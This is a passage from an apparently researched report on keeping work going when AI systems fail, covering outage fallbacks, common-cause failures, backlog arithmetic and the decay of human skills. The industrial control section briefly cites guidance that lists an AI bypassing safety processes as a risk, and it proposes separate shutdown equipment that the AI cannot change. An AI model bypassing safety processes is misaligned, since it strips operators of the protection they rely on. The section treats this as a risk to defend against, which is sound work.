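The order of priority must not depend on the AI. If the AI normally picks out the urgent claims, staff working without it have to find them by hand first. At a minute each, sorting 1,000 claims takes two people a full working day. The office can avoid most of this work by asking on the claim form whether anyone is hurt and whether the claimant can sleep at home that night.

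Handlers who still decide claims by hand should write the instructions, since they know the steps that official procedures leave out. One page for each common type of claim may be enough if it explains who can approve a payment, up to what sum, and whom to call about a doubtful case. The forms should have serial numbers and ask for the same items that the AI system stores, in the same order. Otherwise, someone will have to decipher handwritten notes when the system is running again.

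To check a claim, a handler needs the policy, its limits and the claimant's bank details. The office can save a copy of these records every night on a computer that works without the main network. The copy will lack policies sold since it was saved, so handlers need a rule for those, such as paying for a hotel at once and checking the cover later. Thieves could steal the copy, so the office should encrypt it and include only the items that handlers use.

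Staff also need a way to reach each other. Microsoft's *Service incident mitigation strategies* advises customers whose alerts depend on its email service to send those alerts by phone and text message too, and to have the system call a backup person if the first person doesn't respond. Every notice should include other ways to make contact. The claims office should print the phone numbers of its staff, bank, hotels and garages. It should also tell customers how long they are likely to wait, or many will submit the same claim twice.

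### Another model, simpler software or people

The office can prepare three kinds of backup, and it will probably want more than one. The volumes below are assumptions.

| | Another AI model | Simpler software | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a day | All 1,000 | 250 simple ones | 400 |
| Time to take over | Minutes if engineers have set up the switch, otherwise days | Minutes | An hour to a day |
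| Main weakness | Makes different mistakes from the model the office tested | Pays some bad claims and cannot judge unusual ones | Too slow for the full volume |
| If a regulator bans AI from deciding claims | No use | Still works | Still work |

Only another model could handle the full volume, but a contract with a second supplier alone doesn't provide a working backup. Ticong (2026) writes in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that employees should be able to finish the same task on the backup without requesting access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for engineers to reconnect other software. Slater-Robins (2026) writes in *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* that a recovery plan also has to cover prompts and configurations. The office should keep its own copies of both outside the supplier's service.

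A second supplier can also fail at the same time as the first. On 3 September 2026 three leading AI services had trouble on the same morning:

| Service | Trouble began (UTC) | Trouble ended (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 14:43 | 16:55 | A routing error |

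The companies' own status records support these times, with small differences. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's updates, which begin at 13:26 and give 16:16 as the end of the impact. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) shows that OpenAI began investigating at 14:58, a quarter of an hour after the errors started. Ticong calculated that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes, but ChatGPT may have worked normally for part of that time. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI fixed the routing error at about 15:17 and later recorded another period of errors.

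An office that used Claude with Grok as its backup could have lost both within seven minutes. With ChatGPT as its backup, it would have had 80 minutes before ChatGPT also began having problems. Switching to another Claude model would also have helped a little, because by 15:25 Anthropic was reporting errors in only two models.

Nobody has shown that the three failures had a common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that they could have been a coincidence or caused by a dependency that public status pages don't show. The cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime that day, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised to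 "compute partners" affected by the Memphis outage but didn't name them. A customer of another AI company could not tell from the apology whether its supplier was among them.

Even suppliers that share no equipment may not be independent, because when a popular service fails, its customers switch to the others, which may not have room for them. A contract that reserves capacity on the second model would reduce this risk, but the office would have to pay for it all year.

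### Common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, one event disables both the main system and its backup. Even a small chance of this can outweigh everything else. Suppose the AI and its backup are each down 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for 0.01 per cent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Reliability engineers allow for shared causes with a number called the beta factor, written β, which is the share of each system's downtime that comes from events disabling both:

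share of time both are down ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

Here q is the share of time that each system is down. If β is 10 per cent, the office will be without both for about 9.5 hours a year. A backup that never failed on its own would only reduce this to about 8.75 hours. The office would gain far more by finding what the two systems share and giving each its own.

Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 shows how spare equipment can fail along with the equipment it supports. Microsoft (2026) traced the failure to a hidden Windows defect that made its email service's gateway servers stop responding under heavy load. That day, maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the email gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says the servers could normally have coped with this combination. As capacity fell, the service automatically redistributed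 traffic. This is sensible when a single server breaks, but dangerous when the other servers have the same defect, because it adds to their load.

A Microsoft 365 outage lasted almost 24 hours, though its severity varied by region and time, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. It affected email, Teams, the SharePoint and OneDrive file stores, and the AI assistant Copilot. A firm that relied on Copilot, kept its fallback instructions in SharePoint and contacted its staff through Teams could have lost all three at once.

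*When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack* (Kerner, 2026) describes how some businesses used the telephone to stay in touch with customers and partners. Telephones helped because they did not depend on the failed service. An office that makes its calls through Teams might have lost its phones too. *Microsoft Says Making Progress Fixing One of Its Longest Outages* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes paralysed government offices, traders and businesses. In *Microsoft Outage* (Haranas, Burke and Millward, 2026), companies that resell Microsoft's services spoke of millions of dollars in losses and of effects on customers ranging from police departments to OpenAI and Anthropic, though these are the resellers' impressions rather than measured losses.

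Login systems are another shared weakness, since many products may use the same one. In one incident, OpenAI made a configuration change that disrupted an internal service supporting logins, causing errors in ChatGPT, Codex and the API that other companies' software uses. In another, according to OpenAI, maintenance removed one regional copy of a database that an identity service needed, and the remaining regional capacity could not carry the full load. A claims office has the same weakness if staff use one login for the AI, the backup model and the folder of emergency forms.

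A shared supplier may be several contracts removed from the organization that depends on it. In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that passes claims and payments between US doctors, pharmacies and insurers. Mischari, Grof and Shapiro recount in *AI and the Healthcare House of Cards* that the owner of a physical therapy practice hadn't known that the practice's billing company used Change Healthcare. More than a third of US health care transactions passed through Change Healthcare, so a practice that switched to another billing company might have faced the same disruption.

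To look for such links, the office can list everything that each way of working needs, mark whatever appears on both lists, and then test the items that seem separate:

| What the two might share | How one failure could stop both | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The main computer and the emergency computer stand in the same building | Cut the power to one and see whether the other keeps running |
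| Network | One internet connection carries the AI, the backup and the phone calls | Disconnect it and try to ring a claimant |
| Login | One sign-in service opens every program | Block it for a test user, who then tries to decide a claim |
| Supplier | Two AI companies rent computers in the same centre | Ask both for their data centres and main subcontractors, and require notice of changes |
| Reference data | A wrong policy limit misleads the AI and the staff alike | Compare a sample with the original policies |

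Some suppliers will refuse to identify their subcontractors. The office should then assume that its two AI models might fail together and prepare people or simple rules to handle the urgent work.

### Hospitals without their computers

Several US hospital groups have had to work without their records systems after ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment. These attacks disabled far more than an AI outage would, so they show what happens when a fallback must replace nearly every computer at once.

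Universal Health Services, which has more than 250 facilities, took its systems offline in September 2020. Mischari and colleagues report that staff had no access to patients' histories and kept surgical schedules on whiteboards. The laboratory and pharmacy systems were also down. Recovery took several weeks, and the company put the cost at $67 million, mostly from treating fewer patients and from late billing.

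A cyberattack on Scripps Health in May 2021 led to about 30,000 cancelled appointments, and ambulances took patients elsewhere for weeks. The group had intact backups but could not restore them quickly, partly because it had to rebuild its login system. Recovery took more than a month, and losses reached about $112.7 million. Scripps treated fewer patients on paper than it normally would, and other hospitals had to take some of the rest.

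There is also evidence of harm to patients, though it is harder to interpret. Mischari and colleagues write that multiple studies, which they don't name, link cyber incidents to a relative rise of more than 20 per cent in deaths among hospital inpatients. If 20 in every 1,000 inpatients normally die, a 20 per cent rise would mean four more deaths for every 1,000 inpatients. But a hospital that turns ambulances away may have an unusual mix of patients, which would distort the comparison. The figure also doesn't separate the effect of working on paper from the effect of losing laboratory results, and cannot show how many deaths a better paper process would prevent. Mischari and colleagues invest in companies that sell products for these problems, so they have an interest in presenting the problems as severe.

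Their paper is more useful on how losing AI differs from losing records. Christian Lindmark, the chief technology officer of Stanford's hospitals, says in it that his staff rehearse clinical downtime far more than failures of AI in operational work. A ward may have paper charts ready, while the call centre that reminds patients of appointments has no paper process and has lost half its staff to automation. The call centre needs one too, or at least a list of patients who would be harmed by missing a reminder.

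### Industrial control systems

A water works cannot stop supplying water for a week the way a hospital can postpone some appointments. Its pumps and valves run on operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries published guidance for such sites, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA lists models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes among the risks of adding AI. It asks the owners of critical infrastructure to manage these risks so that essential services stay available and reliable.

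If a model has drifted, operators cannot rely on its estimate of what the plant is doing, so they need instruments they can read without it. If the AI can bypass a safety process, a single fault could disable both normal control and the protection operators count on while they take over. The safety shutdown should therefore run on separate equipment that the AI cannot change.

At a water works where AI sets the chlorine dose, operators could keep a printed table of doses for different flow rates, a kit for testing the water by hand, and a dosing pump with a manual setting. The fixed table would probably waste some chlorine, but operators could use it immediately. They could not postpone treating some of the water, as a claims handler can postpone some claims, so the fallback has to cover the full flow or the site has to reduce supply safely.

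### Clearing the backlog

In the claims office, the unfinished work is still there when the AI comes back. If staff decide 400 of the 1,000 claims that arrive each day, the backlog grows by 600 a day and reaches 1,800 after three working days. A restored system that handles 1,200 claims a day has only 200 to spare after dealing with new ones, so it takes nine more working days to catch up:

days to catch up = days of outage × (arrivals − manual capacity) ÷ (restored capacity − arrivals)

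All three quantities on the right are claims per day, except the length of the outage. Spare capacity in the restored system matters as much as manual capacity:

| Claims decided each day of a three-day outage | Backlog | Working days to clear at 1,200 a day | At 1,050 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 15 | 60 |
| 300, by the normal manual method | 2,100 | 10.5 | 42 |
| 400, with the shorter form and lighter checks | 1,800 | 9 | 36 |
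| 650, with simple rules settling another 250 | 1,050 | 5.25 | 21 |

If the restored system could handle only 1,000 claims a day, it would never catch up. Staff can shorten the catch-up time by continuing to decide claims after the AI returns. Another 100 a day would cut it from nine days to six.

How long each customer waits depends on which claims are handled first. If staff and then the restored system take claims in order of arrival, nobody waits more than two working days, even though the backlog lasts much longer. If the system decides each day's new claims first and uses only its spare capacity for old ones, some people whose claims arrived during the outage will wait nine days or more, close to the office's tolerance of ten. Many systems may take the newest work first by default, so the office should check this setting before restarting.

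Microsoft also had a backlog to clear. According to 365Fanatic, it declared the November incident resolved about 12 hours after the disruption ended, following extended monitoring and the delivery of delayed email. *Microsoft 365 Outage* (Millward, 2026) reports that the company was monitoring the accumulated messages to make sure they all went through. Computers deliver email quickly, but the receiving office still has to deal with it, and a day's delayed messages may arrive at once, including some from customers who also phoned about the same request.

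The office must also enter the 1,200 claims that its staff decided during the three days. At five minutes each, that takes 100 hours, or more than 12 days' work for one person. It should enter them before the AI starts on the backlog, or at least block them from automatic processing. Otherwise, the AI may treat a claim as undecided and pay it again. Before releasing the rest of the backlog, staff should test the restored system on some claims with known answers, because a remaining fault could affect 1,200 decisions on the first day.

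## How fast unused skills fade and how often to practise them

A one-page guide to deciding a claim helps only handlers who still know how to decide one. An office that keeps standby staff therefore needs to know how quickly their unused skills will fade and how often they must practise to stay good enough. Psychologists have studied skill decay, the loss of a trained ability through lack of use, for more than a century, but most of their experiments concern skills that people stopped using altogether rather than skills they still use while working with an AI system.

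### Two large reviews of the evidence

The main estimates come from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. In 1998 Arthur and colleagues combined 189 data points from 53 articles, each comparing people's performance at the end of training with their performance after a period without practice. They measured the loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The average loss was close to zero within a day of training and reached 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. A loss that large would move someone of average skill to about the 8th percentile of the newly trained group.

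*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), a doctoral dissertation, also gives the figure for a year as 1.27 but shows that it comes from only three data points. The losses also did not grow steadily with time. They averaged about 1 standard deviation after one to seven days but 0.65 after one to three months, probably because the experiments at each interval used different tasks. Some of those tasks, such as memorising nonsense syllables, are unlike the work people do in their jobs.

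In *Procedural skill retention and decay*, Tatel and Ackerman (2025) estimated how much performance declines with each month without practice, using 1,344 measured changes from 457 reports. They included only skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, while speed and mixed speed-accuracy scores each fell by 0.06. People had lost half of what they gained from training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed scores.

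This doesn't mean that speed is twice as durable as accuracy, because the monthly losses in the dissertation were too similar to tell apart statistically. Training had raised speed by more than accuracy (1.89 standard deviations against 1.49), so half of the speed gain took longer to disappear. Most of the mixed scores came from medical and dental tasks, which may differ from the others in many ways. Long gaps were also rare, with only 29 of the 493 intervals that Tatel analysed lasting more than six months and nearly half lasting less than a week.

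### What makes skills last longer

Tatel and Ackerman identify four factors that may change the rate of loss: the type of task, its complexity, occasional chances to perform it, and the instructions people receive. In the dissertation, accuracy lasted longer in real-world tasks than in laboratory ones, and skill at complex tasks generally lasted longer than skill at simple ones. These may be the same effect, because the real-world tasks were also more complex. Occasional use cut the monthly loss of accuracy by 0.06 standard deviations, compared with an average loss of 0.08. Its effect on speed was too small to detect.

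People scored on accuracy seemed to lose more accuracy if the experimenter had also told them to be fast, but this effect probably has little to do with skill. A rusty worker can slow down to avoid mistakes or keep the old pace and make more, so a test of speed alone or accuracy alone may miss the loss. If the claims office relies on its staff to decide 400 claims a day, it should measure how many they decide and how many they get right in the same exercise.

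Experience also seems to protect skills. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* (Main and Anderson, 2023) describes a comparison of surgeons trained in keyhole procedures. Experienced surgeons kept most of the skill after 18 months, while novices returned to their pre-training level within 6 to 18 months. A handler who decided claims for 15 years before the AI arrived may therefore need less practice than a recruit who learned on a two-week course.

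### Why a test also retrains people

In 1906 a psychologist named Swift reported teaching himself to type over 50 days, stopping for just over two years, and then retraining for 11 days. He and other early experimenters found that their first attempts after a break were worse than before, but that they relearned the skill much faster than they had first learned it.

Relearning during a test makes decay hard to measure. Suppose a golfer who hasn't played for a year misses the first putt by two feet, then leaves the next nine within six inches of the hole. The average of the ten putts looks good because the golfer relearned during the test. Tatel used only the first attempt where studies reported it, but many reported only an average. In 122 of the results he collected, people tested after more than a week without practice did better than at the end of training. He suspects that relearning,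 unreported practice and trade-offs between speed and accuracy explain many of these cases, and that the true losses are larger than his estimates.

Taking a test is also practice, so it can improve later results. If an office tests the same ten handlers every month, it learns how well people remember with monthly practice. To find out how well they remember after six months without practice, it has to leave some handlers untested for that long.

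How much relearning helps depends on the job. A nurse may have only one chance to restart a patient's heart, while a claims handler who is slow on the Monday of a two-week outage may be back to normal by Thursday. An organisation can accept more skill decay in routine claims than in emergency calls, provided that someone checks the first day's decisions.

### Calculating a practice interval

Suppose the office wants its standby handlers always to keep at least 80 per cent of the accuracy they gained from training. Call this share r, and let H be the number of months it takes handlers to lose half of the gain. The loss is exponential if they lose the same fraction of their remaining gain each month, and linear if they lose the same amount each month.

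Exponential loss: practise every H × ln(1/r) ÷ ln 2 months

Linear loss: practise every 2H × (1 − r) months

With H at 6.5 and r at 0.8, the answers are 2.1 and 2.6 months. The table applies the same formulas to Tatel and Ackerman's other estimates:

| What the office measures | Months until half the gain is lost | Months between sessions to keep 80% (exponential / linear) | Months between sessions to keep 90% (exponential / linear) |
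|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.5 | 2.1 / 2.6 | 1.0 / 1.3 |
| Speed | 13 | 4.2 / 5.2 | 2.0 / 2.6 |
| Mixed | 11 | 3.5 / 4.4 | 1.7 / 2.2 |

It isn't clear which curve best describes how unused skills fade. Main and Anderson cite a review by the UK's General Medical Council which found that clinical skills fade quickly at first and more slowly later, as in exponential loss. Tatel settled on a straight line. Some curves fitted the accuracy data better, but they implied that unused skills sometimes improve.

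The choice of curve matters less than the assumption that people start with their full gain and lose it gradually. Tatel's fitted line for accuracy begins with an immediate drop of 0.25 standard deviations, about a sixth of the gain from training. On that line, people would fall to 80 per cent of their gain in less than three weeks. In a separate set of 39 results, which he calculated differently, the initial drop was only 0.07 standard deviations, and the same decline would take about three months. Two months is therefore a reasonable starting interval between practice sessions, but the data don't determine it closely.

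The formulas also hold only if each session fully restores the skill. If each session restored only half of what handlers had lost, and the office held one every 2.1 months, the handlers would eventually have 83 per cent of their gain just after each session and 67 per cent just before the next. To stay above 80 per cent, they would need a session about every 1.1 months.

Keeping 80 per cent of the gain can still mean many more mistakes. If training raised the share of claims that handlers decide correctly from 60 to 90 per cent, keeping 80 per cent of that gain leaves them at 84 per cent, so their errors rise from 10 to 16 in every 100 claims. The practice interval is also an average, so some people will fall below the target well before their next session.

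### Resuscitation as a check on the calculation

Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) is a useful comparison because hospitals train many people in it and most of them rarely use it. AL-Helih, Al-Ruzzieh and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Competency Retention Among Registered Nurses*, tested 265 nurses at a cancer centre in Jordan. All of them passed the practical test straight after training. The researchers then retested each nurse once, after one, three or six months, and recorded how many needed further training:

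| Where the nurses worked | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical care | 82.9% | 73.3% | 82.9% |
| General care | 74.4% | 92.0% | 90.9% |

These failure rates look far worse than the meta-analysis would suggest, but a nurse who missed any required step failed the test. Under that rule, a small average loss of skill can make most people fail. If a procedure has ten steps and people still get each one right 87 per cent of the time, only about a quarter will complete all ten correctly, assuming that the errors are independent. Different nurses took the test at each interval, so the figures also can't show how any one person's skill changed.

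Other studies measured the parts of CPR separately and found slower decay. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* (Oskar, Prehoda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies, including a randomised trial of 38 emergency department staff in Oman, in which one group had a short refresher at six months. Neither group had got measurably worse by then, but by 12 months the group without the refresher had declined compared with the other.

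Before choosing a practice interval, an organisation therefore has to decide what its staff must still be able to do. The American Heart Association's 2020 guidelines recommended renewing CPR certificates every two years, but the association also runs a programme in which staff practise on a manikin every 90 days. AL-Helih and colleagues' results suggest that even 90 days may be too long after a single course if staff must get every step right.

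### From hand skills to judgement

Tatel and Ackerman excluded tasks like deciding an insurance claim, which requires no physical skill beyond typing. Their figures are used here as a proxy because nobody has collected direct evidence. Judgement may fade faster than their figures suggest. In the 1998 meta-analysis, mental tasks lost 1.15 standard deviations on average and physical tasks 0.75, though the mental tasks included the nonsense syllables. Judgement may instead fade more slowly, since skill at complex tasks lasted longer in the newer data and claims staff who handle difficult cases every day still use part of the skill.

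Practising the separate steps of a job may not preserve the judgement that connects them. Main and Anderson describe a study of 27 surgical trainees who spent time away from operating to do research. When they returned, those who had taken regular tests of basic surgical skills made fewer errors in following set procedures than those who hadn't, but just as many errors of strategy. In the claims office, a drill in looking up policy limits might not make handlers any better at spotting an inflated repair bill.

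Doctors returning to work after a long absence give some idea of how the skills for a whole job fade. Main and Anderson cite an assessment of 62 doctors in a US return-to-practice programme. Fifteen were ready to work with little or no further education, 43 needed structured retraining, and four needed to go back to a hospital training post. Those who were older or had been away longer did worse. The programme may have attracted doctors who already doubted their skills, so these proportions may not apply to all returning professionals.

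### Short sessions, long refreshers and extra training

*Acquiring and Maintaining Technical Skills Using Simulation* (Sullivan, Elshenawy and colleagues, 2019) classifies training by how much skill people still have. Short, frequent maintenance sessions keep a skill from fading. Longer booster sessions are for skills that have begun to fade. Refreshers are the most intensive and are for people who can no longer do the task well enough. Sullivan and colleagues recommend maintenance and booster sessions for rare, dangerous situations, since someone who relies on refreshers may face an emergency just before a refresher is due.

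Practice sessions can be very short. In Tanzania, birth attendants who had completed a course in reviving newborns began practising on a simulator for three to five minutes a week, and deaths in the first 24 hours of life fell. The researchers compared results before and after the change, so something else may have contributed, but even part of that improvement would justify a few minutes a week. A claims handler might similarly work through one old claim every Friday with the AI off.

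Longer sessions held less often can work too. In another study that Sullivan and colleagues describe, a half-day booster nine months after a course improved newborn resuscitation skills at 15 months. In a trial of 112 hospital staff in Oskar and colleagues' review, people who repeated their training after four months were quicker to start a mechanical CPR device at six months. Neither study compared a long session with the same hours split into short ones. Short sessions also have a practical advantage, because an office can spare a handler for 20 minutes more easily than for a day.

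An organisation can also train people more thoroughly at the start. Sullivan and colleagues report that doctors kept their advanced cardiac skills for 14 months after four two-hour sessions, while children's resuscitation skills declined within four months of a single session of one to two hours. These were different skills, so the extra hours may not explain the whole difference.

Overlearning is practice beyond the first successful performance. According to Tatel, a 1992 meta-analysis found that it improved retention by 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur and colleagues found little effect, but 87 per cent of their studies didn't report enough to judge. Tatel suspects that the benefit comes from practising until a task needs almost no attention, which few training courses achieve. A practical version is to require several correct performances in a row. In a trial of 16 trainee doctors, one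 group practised inserting a breathing tube with a video device until they had completed the checklist perfectly twice in a row, while the others learned through ordinary clinical work. The first group's skill held for six months.

Simulation lets people practise emergencies without endangering anyone, and sometimes it works better than more realistic training. In a study of 294 clinicians learning to insert breathing tubes in newborns, those who trained on a simulator still had the skill after a year, while the skill of those who trained on live cats had declined within 18 weeks. But Oskar and colleagues found that researchers relied heavily on simulators and checklists to measure skill as well as to teach it. Only one of the 37 studies examined whether training changed how doctors managed real patients. The claims office has an advantage because its old files are real cases and it knows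 the outcomes of many of them.

People can also train just before a task if they know it is coming. This has improved the quality of CPR, but some studies found no benefit for trainees inserting breathing tubes or performing lumbar punctures. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that such training can restore an old skill but not create a new one. An office could use it before a planned withdrawal of its AI, but not before an unexpected outage.

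### Counting shifts at nuclear reactors

Regulators who want to keep people in practice often count hours or tasks. Airlines have their own version for pilots. One of the most specific rules covers operators of US nuclear power reactors. To keep an active licence, they must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts (56 or 60 hours) each calendar quarter, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, in the position they will fill, before returning to duty. Those hours must include a full tour of the plant and the procedures for handing over a shift, and the plant must certify that the operator's qualifications are current.

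The rule allows gaps of more than five months, since an operator could satisfy it in both quarters by working the required shifts at the beginning of January and the end of June. On the exponential curve, someone who didn't use a skill for five months would keep about 59 per cent of the gain in accuracy.

A shift count also records attendance rather than performance. On a quiet shift an operator may do little except watch instruments, so sixty uneventful hours include no practice in handling a loss of coolant. Bainbridge argued that watching doesn't preserve the ability to take over.

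The regulator also requires operators to pass an operating test every year and a written examination as part of a training programme that lasts no more than two years. They must practise some events every year, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power, and others every two years, including the failure of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. They can use a simulator for those they don't perform at the plant. Operators whose results show a clear need must be able to take an accelerated course.

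These requirements were in force in August 2026 but may change. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), a presentation by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists the operator-licence rules among those under revision. On 1 July, the NRC (2026) also proposed reforms to almost every stage of a reactor's life.

How often someone performs a procedure gives some indication of their skill. In Oskar and colleagues' review, a study of 44 emergency doctors found that those who inserted at least three breathing tubes a year, or supervised at least five, tended to perform proficiently in a test. The doctors weren't assigned to do more or fewer, so the better ones may have sought out the work. In the trial of 16 trainees, neither self-confidence nor clinical experience reliably indicated skill. Main and Anderson found no agreement on how long a health professional can be away from practice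 before needing a test.

Sullivan and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. Everyone takes a short test at each scheduled session, and those who pass can skip the training until the next session. This catches people whose skills fade faster than average without making everyone else repeat a full course.

The claims office could run such a scheme with little extra work. Its staff already decide 50 randomly chosen claims a day without seeing the AI's answers, to check the system's accuracy. If the office shared these among 30 standby handlers, each would decide about 35 a month. Most would be ordinary claims, so the office should also give each handler a few old files on floods, fires and suspected fraud. It should keep a separate count for each type, because a handler who has decided 200 windscreen claims since January may not have looked at a house fire for two years.

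## What routine AI use does to unaided performance

People who work with AI still see cases, unlike the people in most studies of skill decay, but they leave part of the thinking to the AI. Few researchers have measured how this affects unaided performance, which is how well people do a task with the AI switched off, and their results conflict.

People may do badly without AI for three reasons:

| Effect | Example in the claims office | What happens when the AI goes off |
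|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | A handler with 15 years' experience has forgotten how to value a burnt kitchen | The handler does worse than before the AI arrived, but relearns faster than a beginner |
| Never acquiring a skill | A recruit has only ever approved the AI's valuations | The recruit cannot value a kitchen until someone teaches it from the start |
| Relying on the tool while keeping the skill | A handler can value a kitchen but skims the file because the AI usually spots what matters | The handler misses things until the old level of concentration returns |

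Gan and Gan similarly distinguish a reviewer who defers to a tool from one whose competence has declined. A manager can't tell from a single bad test score which problem a person has, and so can't tell whether that person needs practice, teaching or just a reminder that nobody else is checking the file.

### A decline among experienced doctors

The best-known evidence of a decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They worked at four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. After its introduction, the date of each examination determined whether the detector was on.

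The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

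A before-and-after comparison like this cannot isolate lost skill, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. They performed almost twice as many examinations in the second period. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination, or how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel. The centre that started with the highest rate had the biggest fall, of 12 points. Some of that fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary result to follow an unusually high one.

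The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with the AI on, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. They may have lost skill that the AI only partly made up for, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Similar centres without AI would have been a useful comparison. If their detection rates had fallen equally over the same months, the AI would probably not have been the cause.

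Even if the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to lose an ability they were still using on the days without AI. Reduced concentration seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable explanation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and may turn their attention to something else. Doctors might spend less effort scanning every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills they need when the AI is absent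 or wrong. The Polish data cannot show whether this happened, although the average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Budzyń and colleagues reply that they designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than to give definitive conclusions.

They also point out that if routine use makes doctors worse without AI, a trial that compares the same doctors with and without it will exaggerate its benefit. The claims office would make this mistake if it compared its AI with handlers who had already used it for a year. It should measure the handlers' error rate before introducing the AI.

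### Studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

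| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Their unadjusted rate was higher after its removal than at the start, but the difference almost disappears after adjusting for which doctors performed the examinations. Neither group got measurably better or worse at working alone. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error narrowly rules out a fall as large as the Polish one, but not one of about 5 percentage points.

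Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies' results differ because they tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. A decline caused by reliance might disappear once doctors stop using the AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian study did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding those.

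The Polish study is the closer match for an organisation preparing for an outage, because an outage interrupts routine AI use and the first days matter most. The Norwegian averages cover months of work, so they could hide poor performance at the start. They are more relevant to a permanent withdrawal of AI, when people have time to readjust.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found many adenomas before the AI was installed continued to improve, while the others stayed about the same. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the study included 53 doctors and was not randomised. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), adds that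 the study covered only one centre, included no beginners and had developers of the AI among its researchers. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve anyway over three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

The Japanese doctors may have stayed in practice because half of the rooms had no AI. But the Polish doctors also did many examinations without it, so regular unaided work doesn't guarantee stable performance. None of the three studies had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

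In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish finding as a "signal", meaning evidence from a single study or from a design open to other explanations. That seems right, and the Norwegian and Japanese studies, which were not among the nine Sánchez appraised in detail, give further reason for doubt.

### Skills that people never learn

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers have randomly assigned AI to them. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

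KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with ChatGPT solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those working alone, but scored 17 per cent worse on a later test of the same topic. Another group, whose version gave hints without revealing the answer, solved 127 per cent more practice problems than students working alone, but did no better on the test. Students' success with AI was therefore a poor guide to what they had learned. A manager who saw only a recruit's AI-assisted work could similarly misjudge what the recruit can do without AI.

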